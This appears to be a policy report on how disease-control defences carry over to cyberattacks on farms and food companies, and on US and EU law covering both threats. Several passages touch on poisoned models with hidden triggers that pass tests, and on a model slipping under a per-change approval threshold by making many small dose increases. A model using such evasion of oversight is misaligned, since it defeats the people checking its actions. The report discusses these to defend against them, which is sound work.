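Defences that contain damage carry over best. Isolating affected sites, starting again from clean stock and rehearsing for emergencies all work on computers, sometimes faster than on farms. Surveillance, vaccination and tracing carry over only in part, largely because no test for a corrupted model is as dependable as a laboratory test for a virus. Some of the most useful protections for automated food production, such as an alarm that runs separately from the main computer, have no close equivalent in disease control.

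### Finding an attack and containing it

Disease surveillance depends on farmers and vets to notice sick animals, and on laboratories to identify the cause. Schneider, Goodrich Schneider and colleagues say in *Agroterrorism in the US* that the anthrax letters of 2001 showed American authorities they needed a network of laboratories. The nearest digital equivalent to disease surveillance is a good set of logs. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from five other countries advise companies to record all inputs to and outputs from their AI components. The logs should also distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can work out who or what changed a setting.

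Confirming an attack is much harder for software than for disease. Laboratories testing for foot-and-mouth disease all look for the same virus, but corrupted models share no such marker, and one with a hidden trigger may pass every test its owner runs. Li and colleagues note that software for spotting abnormal sensor readings needs good training data, raises false alarms, misses real anomalies and has difficulty detecting new kinds of attack. Comparing several types of sensor helps, but it uses more power and bandwidth. Drape and colleagues cite a British report that attacks on farms are underreported because existing hardware and software can't detect them.

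Warnings help only people who can act on them. In 2001, Britain's neighbours could respond to its warning by slaughtering recently imported animals. Romania's alert about the French refrigerator attack may not have protected its own shops from the second wave. A shop whose controller no longer receives updates may have to replace the controller, which takes time.

Disconnecting a network is a close counterpart to banning animal movements. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) recommends taking equipment controls off the public internet and separating them from office networks before anything goes wrong. It also recommends preparing to run part of a system while it is cut off from the rest, which is called "islanding". A company can disconnect within minutes, whereas Britain took four days from the first suspicion of foot-and-mouth disease to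 ban livestock movements. Co-op's attackers said that its disconnection stopped them from locking its data. Their account may be unreliable, though they had no obvious reason to credit Co-op.

Isolation does little against an attack that reaches every site at the same time, and it can't remove false data that a model has already learned. It can also stop an AI system from working if the system runs in a distant data centre. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection. They also prefer designs in which the farm or factory sends data to the AI without giving it permanent inbound access.

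### Removing the damage and preventing more

When foot-and-mouth disease breaks out in a country that is normally free of it, vets kill the infected and exposed animals to remove the source of the virus, rather than trying to cure them. IT staff often wipe and rebuild a hacked computer for a similar reason, because cleaning it would leave doubts about what the intruder had hidden. The case for replacing a poisoned model is just as strong, since Reese and colleagues found that nobody can yet reliably remove a hidden fault without damaging the model.

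Rebuilding is far cheaper and faster than restocking a farm, because a company with intact backups, as JBS had, can copy its software.

Backups are more like a seed bank than a vaccine bank, because they hold copies of what a company has lost rather than the means to protect animals that are still healthy. A backup is useful only if it predates the attack. Suppose a farm keeps 90 days of backups, someone alters its fertiliser records in mid-April, and the farmer discovers this in mid-October. The oldest backup dates from July, so every copy contains the false records. Keeping one offline copy from each season would avoid this. CISA recommends testing backups routinely, since a company that has never tried to restore one may discover too late that it doesn't work.

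Vaccination and patching (updating software to fix a weakness) both give protection in advance, but vaccination also helps animals that have not had the vaccine. Suppose each infected animal in an unprotected herd would infect four others. If a vaccine fully protects three-quarters of the herd, each infected animal infects only one other on average, and slightly wider coverage will make the outbreak die out. In general, the share that needs protection is

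1 − 1/R

where R is the number of animals each case would infect in an unprotected herd.

Patching some computers protects the others only against malicious software that spreads between computers. Someone who searches the internet for exposed refrigerators can attack the unpatched ones directly, even if 99% have been patched.

Patches are easier to distribute than vaccines. A foot-and-mouth vaccine has to match the strain, and someone has to give it to each animal. Importers may also avoid vaccinated livestock, because antibodies from some vaccines look like signs of infection. A software supplier can send an update to every customer within hours, though this also means a bad update can reach all of them, as CrowdStrike's did. Old devices, like most of the hacked refrigerators, may get no updates. Training learned models to resist altered images also doesn't always work, as the lemon leaf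 experiment showed.

### Tracing and rehearsing

Animal records let vets trace where an infected cow came from and which other farms it visited. Food companies keep similar records so they can recall products, though Schneider and colleagues point out that by the time of a recall the product may be on a lorry, in a shop or in someone's kitchen. The digital counterpart is data provenance, a record of where data came from and who changed it. Companies can also ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a software product, which would help them find every machine that uses a faulty component.

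The best evidence for provenance as a defence comes from Gyevnár and colleagues' experiment, in which source checks succeeded, though it did not involve farms. Once a model has learned from the data, an investigator usually can't trace one bad answer to one bad record, because training blends millions of records much as a grain elevator blends harvests. Provenance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a faulty soil probe can send wrong readings with a perfect record of their origin.

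Exercises need the least adaptation. Quality Assurance Magazine describes staff at food plants who "red team" their own facilities, playing the attacker to expose weaknesses. Security specialists red team computer networks and AI models in the same way. Food Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that USDA's food inspection service encourages training and exercises at the plants it regulates, where food defence plans are voluntary.

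Exercises are less useful when their assumptions are unrealistic. Britain had planned for a far smaller outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease than the one it faced in 2001. A retailer that rehearses the failure of one shop could be just as unprepared for the failure of 200.

### How food companies assess their weak points

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and USDA have used a method called CARVER plus Shock to examine food supply chains. It began as a military tool for choosing targets. Under FDA's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009), a team agrees on the type of attack to consider, assembles experts and draws a flow chart of production. The team then scores each point on the chart from 1 to 10 for seven attributes and plans protection for the points with the highest totals.

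| Attribute | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Criticality | Harm to public health and the economy |
| Accessibility | How easily an attacker can physically reach the place and leave |
| Recuperability | How long production takes to recover |
| Vulnerability | How easily an attack would succeed |
| Effect | Share of total production lost through an attack on one facility |
| Recognizability | How easily an attacker can identify the place |
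| Shock | Combined health, psychological and national economic impact |

The method needs several changes before it can cover models and data. The most obvious is to the accessibility scale, which is based on fences, locked rooms and how long an intruder could stay unobserved. A computer in a guarded room therefore gets a low score even if anyone can reach it over the internet. The primer's list of necessary experts also includes toxicologists and radiologists but no software experts.

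The effect score also misses shared weaknesses. If 600 farms each produced 0.1% of a country's milk and all relied on one feeding model, each farm would score 1 or 2 for effect, because an attack on it alone would affect less than 1% of production. An attack on the model could affect 60% of production, which would score 9 or 10. To include the model, the team would need a second flow chart showing how data travel from sensors and suppliers through models to machines.

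Adding up the scores can also mislead. A place that scores 9 on six attributes and 1 on accessibility totals 55, more than a place that scores 7 on all seven (49), even though the first is almost impossible to reach. Multiplying the scores would reverse the order. Detection delay has no separate score, though the primer's worksheet for estimating deaths includes the share of food that people buy and eat before a warning. It should have one for corrupted data, which may cause harm for a whole season.

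FDA's intentional adulteration rule requires large food companies to carry out a similar assessment. The rule covers 3,400 firms with 9,800 facilities, according to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*. For each production step, a company must consider the possible scale of harm to public health, the degree of physical access to the product, and an attacker's ability to contaminate it. The company must then protect the vulnerable steps, monitor the protection, correct failures and verify that the whole process works. FDA's draft guidance emphasises attackers inside the company, and insiders would also be a sensible starting point for protecting training data.

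The rule does not cover farms or the manufacture of animal feed, and it aims to prevent large-scale harm to health, not shortages. GAO's *Grocery Store Attacks Highlight a Growing Food Safety Concern* treats the European refrigerator attacks as a food safety problem, but the rule would be a poor fit for them because the attackers never touched the food.

An FDA official says in *Protecting the Food Supply from Intentional Adulteration, such as Acts of Terrorism* that companies may use any assessment method with the required elements, so a company could start assessing remote access now. The FDA rule requires a new analysis every three years, or sooner in certain circumstances, such as when protection isn't working properly. A supplier might retrain a model dozens of times in that time, so retraining or adding a new data source should also prompt one.

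Britain's national standards body, BSI, has already revised PAS 96, its free food defence guide, to help companies withstand cyberattacks (*New guidance helps food and drink sector boost resilience to cyber threats*, 2026). Companies use the guide to work out who might attack them, how, where they are vulnerable and how they can stop an attack. BSI's announcement notes that cyberattackers don't need direct access to a site. *PAS 96:2026* (2026) also covers continuity of supply, which the FDA rule leaves out. But the guide is voluntary, so companies with weak security can ignore it.

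### What would get cyberattacks reported?

Governments often pay farmers for animals that vets kill to stop a disease, partly because farmers would otherwise have a strong reason not to report it. Suppose a farmer's herd is worth $500,000. A farmer who reports a disease loses the herd, receives compensation for part of its value, and loses another $100,000 while the farm stands idle. If the farmer stays quiet, there is an even chance that nobody finds out and the disease costs $100,000. Otherwise officials discover it, cull the herd and pay nothing, and the farmer loses $600,000. Staying quiet therefore costs $350,000 on average, so reporting costs less if compensation covers more than half the herd's value.

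If the chance of discovery is only 20%, staying silent costs $200,000 on average, and compensation has to exceed 80%. Testing and compensation therefore partly substitute for each other. California's compulsory milk tests made discovery almost certain.

Compensating farmers does not guarantee that they will report disease. Britain compensated farmers during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, but the farm where it probably began had not reported the disease. Generous payments can also weaken farmers' incentive to keep disease out, unless the government pays less to farms that neglected basic precautions.

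This system doesn't transfer well to cyberattacks, because nobody destroys a company's property when it reports an intrusion. Companies fear lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators. Public money for hacked companies would do little to ease those fears, and it could subsidise poor security or even ransoms. Confidentiality and a promise that regulators won't use a prompt report against the company should help more. Small farms may also need a reason to call, such as free help from a technician who can get the feeders working again. Drape and colleagues note that few farms have a plan for responding to a cyberattack, so many farmers may not know whom to call.

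Farmers can't report an attack they haven't noticed, even if they have an incentive to. Software suppliers are better placed to notice one because they can compare thousands of farms. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre want AI suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that a product may give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If contracts required this, the rule would work somewhat like compulsory milk testing, because neither depends on the farmer's willingness to come forward. But suppliers may also be reluctant to report problems that could hurt their reputation, and there seems to be no published trial of what makes farms or their suppliers report cyber incidents.

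### Defences that work only on machines

Operators can switch a pump to manual control if its automation is attacked, a defence that has no equivalent for sick livestock. CISA urges operators to keep practising manual operation. Manual work is slower, but it kept food on sale at M&S after the 2025 attack. Practice matters more as automation improves, because people who rely on AI can lose the skills they would need if it failed. Falling back on an ordinary timer or thermostat may be more realistic than asking two people to feed 10,000 animals by hand.

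Farm animal welfare law already requires some independent protection. The EU's *Council Directive 98/58/EC* (1998) requires farms where animals depend on artificial ventilation to have a backup system and a regularly tested alarm. It also requires essential automated equipment to be inspected at least once a day. Scottish rules, in *General Conditions Under Which Farmed Animals Must Be Bred or Kept*, add that the alarm must work even if the mains electricity fails.

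Lawmakers required ventilation alarms with breakdowns in mind, but animals also need air when someone has deliberately switched off a fan. An alarm protects against sabotage only if intruders can't silence it through the system they have already entered. France's blood service apparently benefited from a separate monitor of this kind in November 2026.

Hard limits restrict what a machine can do, whatever instructions it receives. Milk processing has strict limits of this kind. Eurotherm, which sells recording equipment to dairies, quotes an FDA model code under which the computer responsible for a pasteuriser's safety must have no other role in the plant's routine operation. A corrupted scheduling model might then waste milk but should be unable to change the safety controls. The *Alabama Administrative Code* also requires seals on new pasteurisation systems. Similarly, a cut-out that software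 couldn't override might have prevented some of the fires in French shops. However, a limit set too low can stop a pump from delivering enough water in a heatwave.

CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. But a person who receives too many approval requests may start approving them without looking. And if a farm requires approval only for dose changes above 20%, a model could raise the dose by 5% ten times, or 63% in total, without anyone reviewing it. The farm should therefore limit the total change over a season as well as the size of each change.

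### Diverse farms or central surveillance?

Perez and colleagues argue that defence should begin with how farms are organised. Mixed crops make it harder for a disease to spread, and they think a mixture of sensors, software and suppliers would similarly stop one attack from reaching every farm. They propose federated learning as a way for farms to share knowledge without giving up local control of data. Each farm trains a model locally and sends only the resulting changes to a common model.

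Perez and colleagues contrast this with proposals for biological intelligence, or BIOINT, a system that would continuously sample genetic material from farms, people and the environment and use AI to analyse it across government agencies. They say the centralised plans could cost billions of dollars and would give the monitored communities no share in running the system.

They concede that a central system is faster because it can compare samples from many regions at once. They reply that existing surveillance may have missed the virus that causes COVID-19 for about two months, that an attacker would have to deceive many local networks instead of one, and that farmers notice things that remote sequencing misses. Only the second point is a clear advantage of local control. The COVID-19 delay shows that central systems can fail, but not that local ones would have been quicker. In early 2024,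 vets noticed that Texas cows were ill, but identifying H5N1 still required a laboratory.

The evidence for diverse farming is also indirect. Perez and colleagues cite research showing that diversified farms resisted and recovered from two hurricanes better than single-crop farms, but a hurricane doesn't spread from farm to farm or adapt to defences. They acknowledge that cooperatives can fail through exclusion, internal conflict or capture by a powerful few, and that existing policies and markets make it hard for farms to diversify. Federated learning also creates a security weakness, because nobody at the centre can inspect the raw data for poisoned records.

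With many software suppliers, some may also have weaker security. Suppose one well-protected platform serves every farm and has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. Replacing it with ten independent platforms of equal size, each with a 3% chance of failure, would triple the average yearly loss. But the chance of losing at least half the farms in the same year would fall from 1% to less than one in 100,000. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a national shortage is than a series of local ones. It also depends on whether the ten platforms are independent, because much of the benefit disappears if they all use the same language model.

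Central agencies also have practical limits. Geller's *Federal agencies missing opportunities to help protect food sector from cyber threats* (2026) reports that USDA and FDA said they lacked the staff and resources to fulfil all their duties to protect infrastructure. A day after GAO published its audit, ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026) reported that an attack on USDA had affected a tool for paying farmers. ABC News relied on unnamed sources and didn't suggest that anyone tampered with disease data, but a national surveillance system would be an attractive target.

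Combining central and local designs seems better than using either alone, and Perez and colleagues accept some central capacity for identifying diseases. Pooling samples helps laboratories, but there is little benefit in putting pumps and feeders under a single point of control. Farms could keep varied equipment and their own records while a central laboratory confirms diseases and sends out warnings. The main difficulty would be getting local groups to share bad news quickly.

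### The defences compared

| Defence against disease | Digital counterpart | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and laboratories | Logs, monitoring and shared warnings | In part | No general test for a corrupted model |
| Movement bans | Disconnecting networks | Yes | Quick, but too late if every site fails at once |
| Culling | Wiping and rebuilding systems | Yes | Clean copies are cheap, if they exist |
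| Vaccination | Patching | In part | Patched computers don't shield unpatched ones from a direct attack |
| Vaccine banks | Backups | No | Backups are essential, but they replace losses instead of preventing them |
| Animal tracing | Data provenance | In part | Training blends records together |
| Exercises | Red teaming and recovery drills | Yes | The method is almost the same |
| Vulnerability assessments | Assessments of models and data | In part | Current methods focus on physical access |
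| Compensation for culled animals | Payments to hacked companies | No | Reporting a cyberattack doesn't destroy property |
| Diverse crops and herds | Varied software and suppliers | In part | Fewer national failures, possibly more local ones |

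## Who is responsible, and does the law cover both threats?

American law covers both threats, but unevenly. The government can quarantine a farm to stop a disease, but it has few powers to make farms or food companies secure their computers. The European Union has stricter rules for larger food companies and, from December 2027, for new digital products. Those rules do not require anyone to repair the old refrigerator controllers that attackers took over in 2026.

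### How the United States divides the work

Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. It told USDA to regulate laboratories that hold the most dangerous animal and plant diseases. It also let FDA register food facilities, require notice of imports and detain suspect food. Food companies had to keep records of their suppliers and customers, but farms were exempt. Another law that year created the Department of Homeland Security, which took over most agricultural inspections at the border from USDA.

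The Bioterrorism Act dealt with diseases and contaminated food, not computers. In National Security Memorandum 16, signed in November 2022, President Biden asked agencies to prepare for cyberattacks on food and farming as well as biological and chemical threats. USDA's National Farm Security Action Plan of July 2025 also covers cyber and biological threats, but puts plant and animal health in one part and critical infrastructure in another. The memorandum and the plan direct government departments and don't create security duties for farms.

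| Agency | Role in a disease attack | Role in a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| USDA | Diagnoses animal and plant diseases, restricts movements and orders culls | Leads federal support for the food sector, jointly with FDA |
| FDA | Oversees animal feed and most food other than meat and poultry | Leads federal support for the food sector, jointly with USDA |
| Homeland Security | Inspects farm goods at the border and coordinates its own preparations for terrorism | Warns companies and helps them recover, through CISA |
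| FBI | Investigates suspected crimes | Investigates intrusions and tries to identify the attackers |

USDA and FDA have both biological and cyber duties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Ownership, Control, and Influence (FOCI) Risks*, the two agencies identify four main categories of risk to the food and agriculture sector: contamination and disruption, disease and pests, severe weather, and cybersecurity. Their responsibilities extend from farms and grain elevators to supermarkets.

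Within USDA, the Office of Homeland Security does much of this work. According to USDA testimony published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), the office designs exercises for potentially catastrophic threats, including agroterrorism, and led one in El Paso, Texas, in January 2026. It also supports health analysts at fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence.

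Homeland Security also has a coordinating role. The *Securing our Agriculture and Food Act*, printed in the Congressional Record, was a 2016 House bill to coordinate the department's efforts to defend food, farming and animals against terrorism. Congress enacted a later version in 2017.

CISA's *Food and Agriculture Sector* page lists a joint warning from the FBI, USDA and FDA about criminals who used fraudulent business emails to steal food. Those thefts were fraud rather than sabotage, but the same agencies would have to cooperate after an attack on a food plant's controls. The company might need CISA's help with its computers, the FBI's with the criminal investigation, and USDA's or FDA's with any unsafe food.

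Both kinds of attack are crimes. The federal ban on biological weapons covers agents that harm animals or plants, and a separate law covers hacking. Before officials have a suspect, USDA can quarantine a farm and have infected animals killed, but no federal agency has a general power to order a farmer to update software or disconnect an exposed controller.

### What the November 2026 audit found

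GAO examined how well USDA and FDA were carrying out the cybersecurity side of 16 requirements in a defence law for fiscal year 2021. The agencies met 11 and partly met or did not meet the other five, which all concerned information sharing or emergency preparedness.

Those gaps are serious because they affect what happens once an attack has begun. One company's discovery can protect others only if the warning reaches them, and a company that has lost its ordering system needs to know which agency to call. The industry groups that GAO consulted already send cyber alerts and guidance, but they saw a greater need for collaboration with the government.

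USDA and FDA both told GAO that they lacked the staff and resources to meet every requirement. GAO recommended that they assess whether they could change their priorities or needed more resources, so the audit does not establish how much of the problem more money would solve. The audit is also a better measure of the agencies' work than of the sector's security, because the agencies could meet all 16 requirements while many farms still used equipment with known weaknesses.

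FDA has also fallen behind on defending food against contamination. Agri-Pulse's *FDA lags on compliance with food safety law* describes an earlier GAO report that found the agency had not issued required guidance on intentional adulteration. Officials blamed competing priorities and a reorganisation in 2024. The shortage of staff time may therefore affect both kinds of food defence.

USDA also has trouble securing its own AI, which it uses to help estimate crop yields, identify supply chain risks and make permitting decisions. FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that the department's inspector general found that USDA lacked required controls and had put adoption ahead of safeguards. These gaps weaken USDA's position as an adviser to farmers on AI security, though the report described possible vulnerabilities and no known attack.

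### The agroterrorism exercise bill

In September 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Civil Preparedness for Agroterrorism Exercise Act of 2026*, which Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, had introduced in June. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to hold a nationwide exercise on preventing, responding to and recovering from an agroterrorist attack. Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments would take part, along with private companies, and look for gaps in their preparations.

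*Dale Strong's bill to protect American agriculture from terrorist threats* (Yaffee, 2026) describes the House vote as unanimous, but it was a voice vote, which leaves no count of who was for or against. The bill still needs Senate approval and will expire unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

In *Chairman Strong Leads Hearing* (Office of Rep. Dale Strong), Strong warns of chemical and biological attacks and of cyberattacks on the technology that farms depend on. But an exercise about deliberate disease alone would apparently satisfy the bill. Homeland Security could still include a computer failure, and it would learn more by doing so, because disease control depends on working laboratories and records.

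### What the farm bill would change

The farm bill is a law that sets American farm and food policy for several years at a time. The House passed its version 224 to 200 on 30 April 2026, and the Senate agriculture committee approved a different one 12 to 11 in September. Both versions would expand the duties of USDA's Office of Homeland Security and let it exchange staff with intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026).

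| Subject | House version | Senate committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | Yearly crisis simulations involving several sectors | Cybersecurity exercises with industry |
| Risk assessments | Weaknesses in critical food and farm infrastructure, with reports to Congress | Cybersecurity risks, assessed with federal and state governments, with reports to Congress |
| Intelligence | Staff exchanges | Staff exchanges, warnings about foreign threats and a formal link to intelligence agencies |
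| Foreign-owned farmland | Tighter disclosure and a ban on purchases by people linked to foreign adversaries | Tighter disclosure and referral of risky deals for a security review |

Only the Senate committee's version had a section specifically on cybersecurity, although the House's broader risk assessments could have included computers. The Senate version would also have set up a voluntary certification scheme for pig farms, with up to $4.5 million a year, covering biosecurity, tracing and readiness for foreign diseases. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026) has sections on biosecurity planning and on grants for protecting farming and food.

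On Sunday 6 December, agriculture committee leaders from both chambers released an agreed text that replaces the two versions. Cameron (2026), in *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*, reports that it includes new disclosure rules for foreign purchases of farmland and limits on agricultural research with foreign partners. The text published by the Senate Agriculture Committee also has a section on cybersecurity in the electronic system that pays food benefits. Neither chamber had passed the text when it was released, and the leaders planned to attach it to a government funding package with a deadline of 11 December.

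Two smaller bills deal more directly with farm cybersecurity. One, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would require USDA to report on the sector's cyber risks every two years and run simulation exercises. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the bill would provide $1 million a year for the exercises and has seen no action since it went to a subcommittee in March 2025. The other, described in Congress Docket's *Agriculture Cybersecurity Centers*, would fund five regional university centres to study and improve the sector's defences.

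Exercises and risk assessments attract support from both parties partly because they cost little and don't require companies to change anything. They can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, or that two agencies each expect the other to act. But none of these assessment and exercise provisions would require a company to secure its controllers.

### What European law requires

The EU's main cybersecurity law for important industries is a 2022 directive known as NIS2. It covers food companies in wholesale distribution and in industrial production and processing, generally those with at least 50 staff or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. They must manage their cyber risks, including risks from suppliers, and plan how to keep operating during an attack. They must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident, a fuller notification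 within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month. EU countries must set the maximum fine for a food company to at least €7 million or 1.4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most farms are outside NIS2 because they are small or do not count as industrial food producers. Many independent shops, such as the small butchers among the French victims, are also outside it. A supermarket chain that runs its own wholesale business is more likely to be covered. If it is, its duties should extend to the refrigerators it depends on. The rules vary by country because each has to write the directive into national law and most missed the October 2024 deadline.

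The United States also has a reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires covered companies to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The Act leaves CISA to define which companies are covered. CISA's 2024 draft rule proposed no special test for food and farming and relied on company size, which would leave out most farms. Unlike NIS2, the Act does not set security standards.

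The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, not the businesses that use them. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to provide security updates for a period that reflects how long a product is expected to last, normally at least five years. Since September 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, even in products sold before then. But as Martin explains, manufacturers are not legally required to fix the old controllers involved in the refrigerator attacks.

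This gap will close slowly because the support duty generally doesn't apply to products sold before the December 2027 deadline unless someone substantially modifies them later. A refrigerator controller sold in November 2027 could run for 15 years without being covered.

The law may even have encouraged one manufacturer to stop supporting old equipment early. In October 2025 the Danish company Danfoss announced a "hard End of Service" policy for some products. It told customers that continued support "would place Danfoss under new legal obligations to maintain security updates", Martin reports. Early withdrawal is a real drawback of making support compulsory, but the Act probably doesn't fully explain Danfoss's decision. According to the Act's preamble, security updates don't normally count as substantial modifications, so patching a product already in a shop should not bring it under the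 new rules. Danfoss may have been thinking of continued sales, and companies also retire old products for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Does the AI Act reach farm AI?

The EU's AI Act covers some farm AI but leaves most of it lightly regulated. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, but not in supplying food. A model that plans irrigation on one farm, diagnoses leaf disease or calculates how much to feed a cow would not normally count as high-risk.

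As adopted in 2024, the Act also treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of certain machinery that needs an outside inspection. This could include software that stops a harvesting robot from hitting a worker. Tractors come under separate vehicle rules. Companies that provide general-purpose models have their own duties, and those with the most powerful models must protect the models against cyberattack. This protection may benefit a farmer who asks a chatbot about fertiliser, but nobody has to test whether the chatbot's advice is safe.

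The Act already requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes, a rule that would suit farm AI. Lawmakers could extend it to systems that control feeding, ventilation or irrigation on very large sites, without applying it to a phone app that identifies weeds.

For now, the Cyber Resilience Act will probably do more for farm AI. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. It should make a feeding system harder to break into and easier to update. However, a secure device can still run a model trained on bad data.

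### Should small farms face binding rules?

The best argument for binding rules is that an attack on a business with weak security often harms people outside the business too. When Co-op's deliveries failed, people on Scottish islands had less food to buy. A company deciding how much to spend on security has little reason to consider this harm. Voluntary guidance also tends to reach the companies that already care about the problem.

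Rules would not stop every attack. JBS spent heavily on IT and still had to close its American beef plants. There seems to be no published evidence yet that NIS2 has reduced successful attacks on food companies.

The cost of following rules is also hardest on small farms, because much of it is fixed. If an annual audit and its paperwork cost $5,000, that would be 5% of sales for a farm that sells $100,000 of produce and 0.1% for one that sells $5 million. Few small farmers employ anyone who could do this work, and some might go back to paper or give up useful equipment.

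A size threshold would avoid much of this burden. Exempting small family farms would spare about nine in ten American farms and still leave about three-quarters of production under the rules. The threshold would not address the risk of many farms failing at once, though, because thousands of exempt farms could depend on one software supplier.

It therefore makes more sense to put most of the duty on companies that sell shared software and equipment, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. One manufacturer can fix a flaw for every customer, so 10,000 farmers don't each have to find it and work out what to do. Farmers would still pay something through higher prices and need to install the updates. Very large farms and processors could have their own duties, such as reporting incidents and staying able to run essential equipment by hand.

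Governments could also attach conditions to money they already plan to spend. The House version of the farm bill would have allowed conservation payments to cover up to 90% of the cost of precision agriculture technology. USDA could limit such payments to products with guaranteed security updates. This would influence what manufacturers sell without penalising farmers who don't want a subsidy.

Direct help for small farms would need a bigger budget. The Senate committee's version proposed $10 million a year for technical assistance and grants to small farms. Each grant could be up to $25,000, for purposes such as equipment repairs and upgrades, so the full amount would fund 400 grants of the maximum size a year.

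### Who should be allowed to repair a tractor?

Modern tractors and milking robots often need the manufacturer's software to diagnose a fault or accept a new part. Farmers who campaign for a right to repair want the same tools and information that authorised dealers have. A farmer can lose part of the crop if a machine breaks down during harvest, and the nearest dealer may be hours away or fully booked.

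Manufacturers reply that wider access to their software could let someone disable safety features, evade emissions limits or introduce malicious code. The risk is real if a repair tool gives its user deep control over many machines, since a stolen copy would be valuable to an attacker. But dealers' tools can be stolen too, and limiting repairs to dealers does not make the software secure. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission told Congress that "scant evidence" supported manufacturers' justifications for repair restrictions across a range of products. In January 2025 it sued the tractor maker John Deere, alleging that its restrictions raised farmers' repair costs.

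Central control also has risks. CNN reported that in 2022, after Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealership in the Ukrainian city of Melitopol, someone locked the machines remotely. This was good for the owners, but it also showed that a farm's equipment can depend on a remote system that the farmer doesn't control.

The two sides are arguing about several kinds of access, which the law can treat separately. Reading a fault code or fitting a replacement sensor doesn't require permission to rewrite the software that controls the brakes. Manufacturers can publish diagnostic tools and still make a machine reject any update that lacks a valid digital signature showing who issued the update and that nobody has altered it. Colorado's 2023 law, the first in the United States to guarantee a right to repair farm equipment, requires manufacturers to provide parts, tools and software but doesn't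 let owners permanently disable safety warnings or evade emissions rules. EU law requires tractor makers to give independent repairers access to repair information.

The security argument for restricting repairs is weakest once a manufacturer has stopped supporting a product. If Danfoss no longer updates a controller, its known flaws will stay unfixed as long as nobody else can change the software. A right to repair would help only if someone had the skill and the code needed to write a safe update. That is unlikely for a single farm or shop but possible for a company that maintains hundreds of them. However, publishing the code could help attackers find more flaws in machines that nobody has updated. For many old controllers, the safer option is to take them off the internet or replace them.
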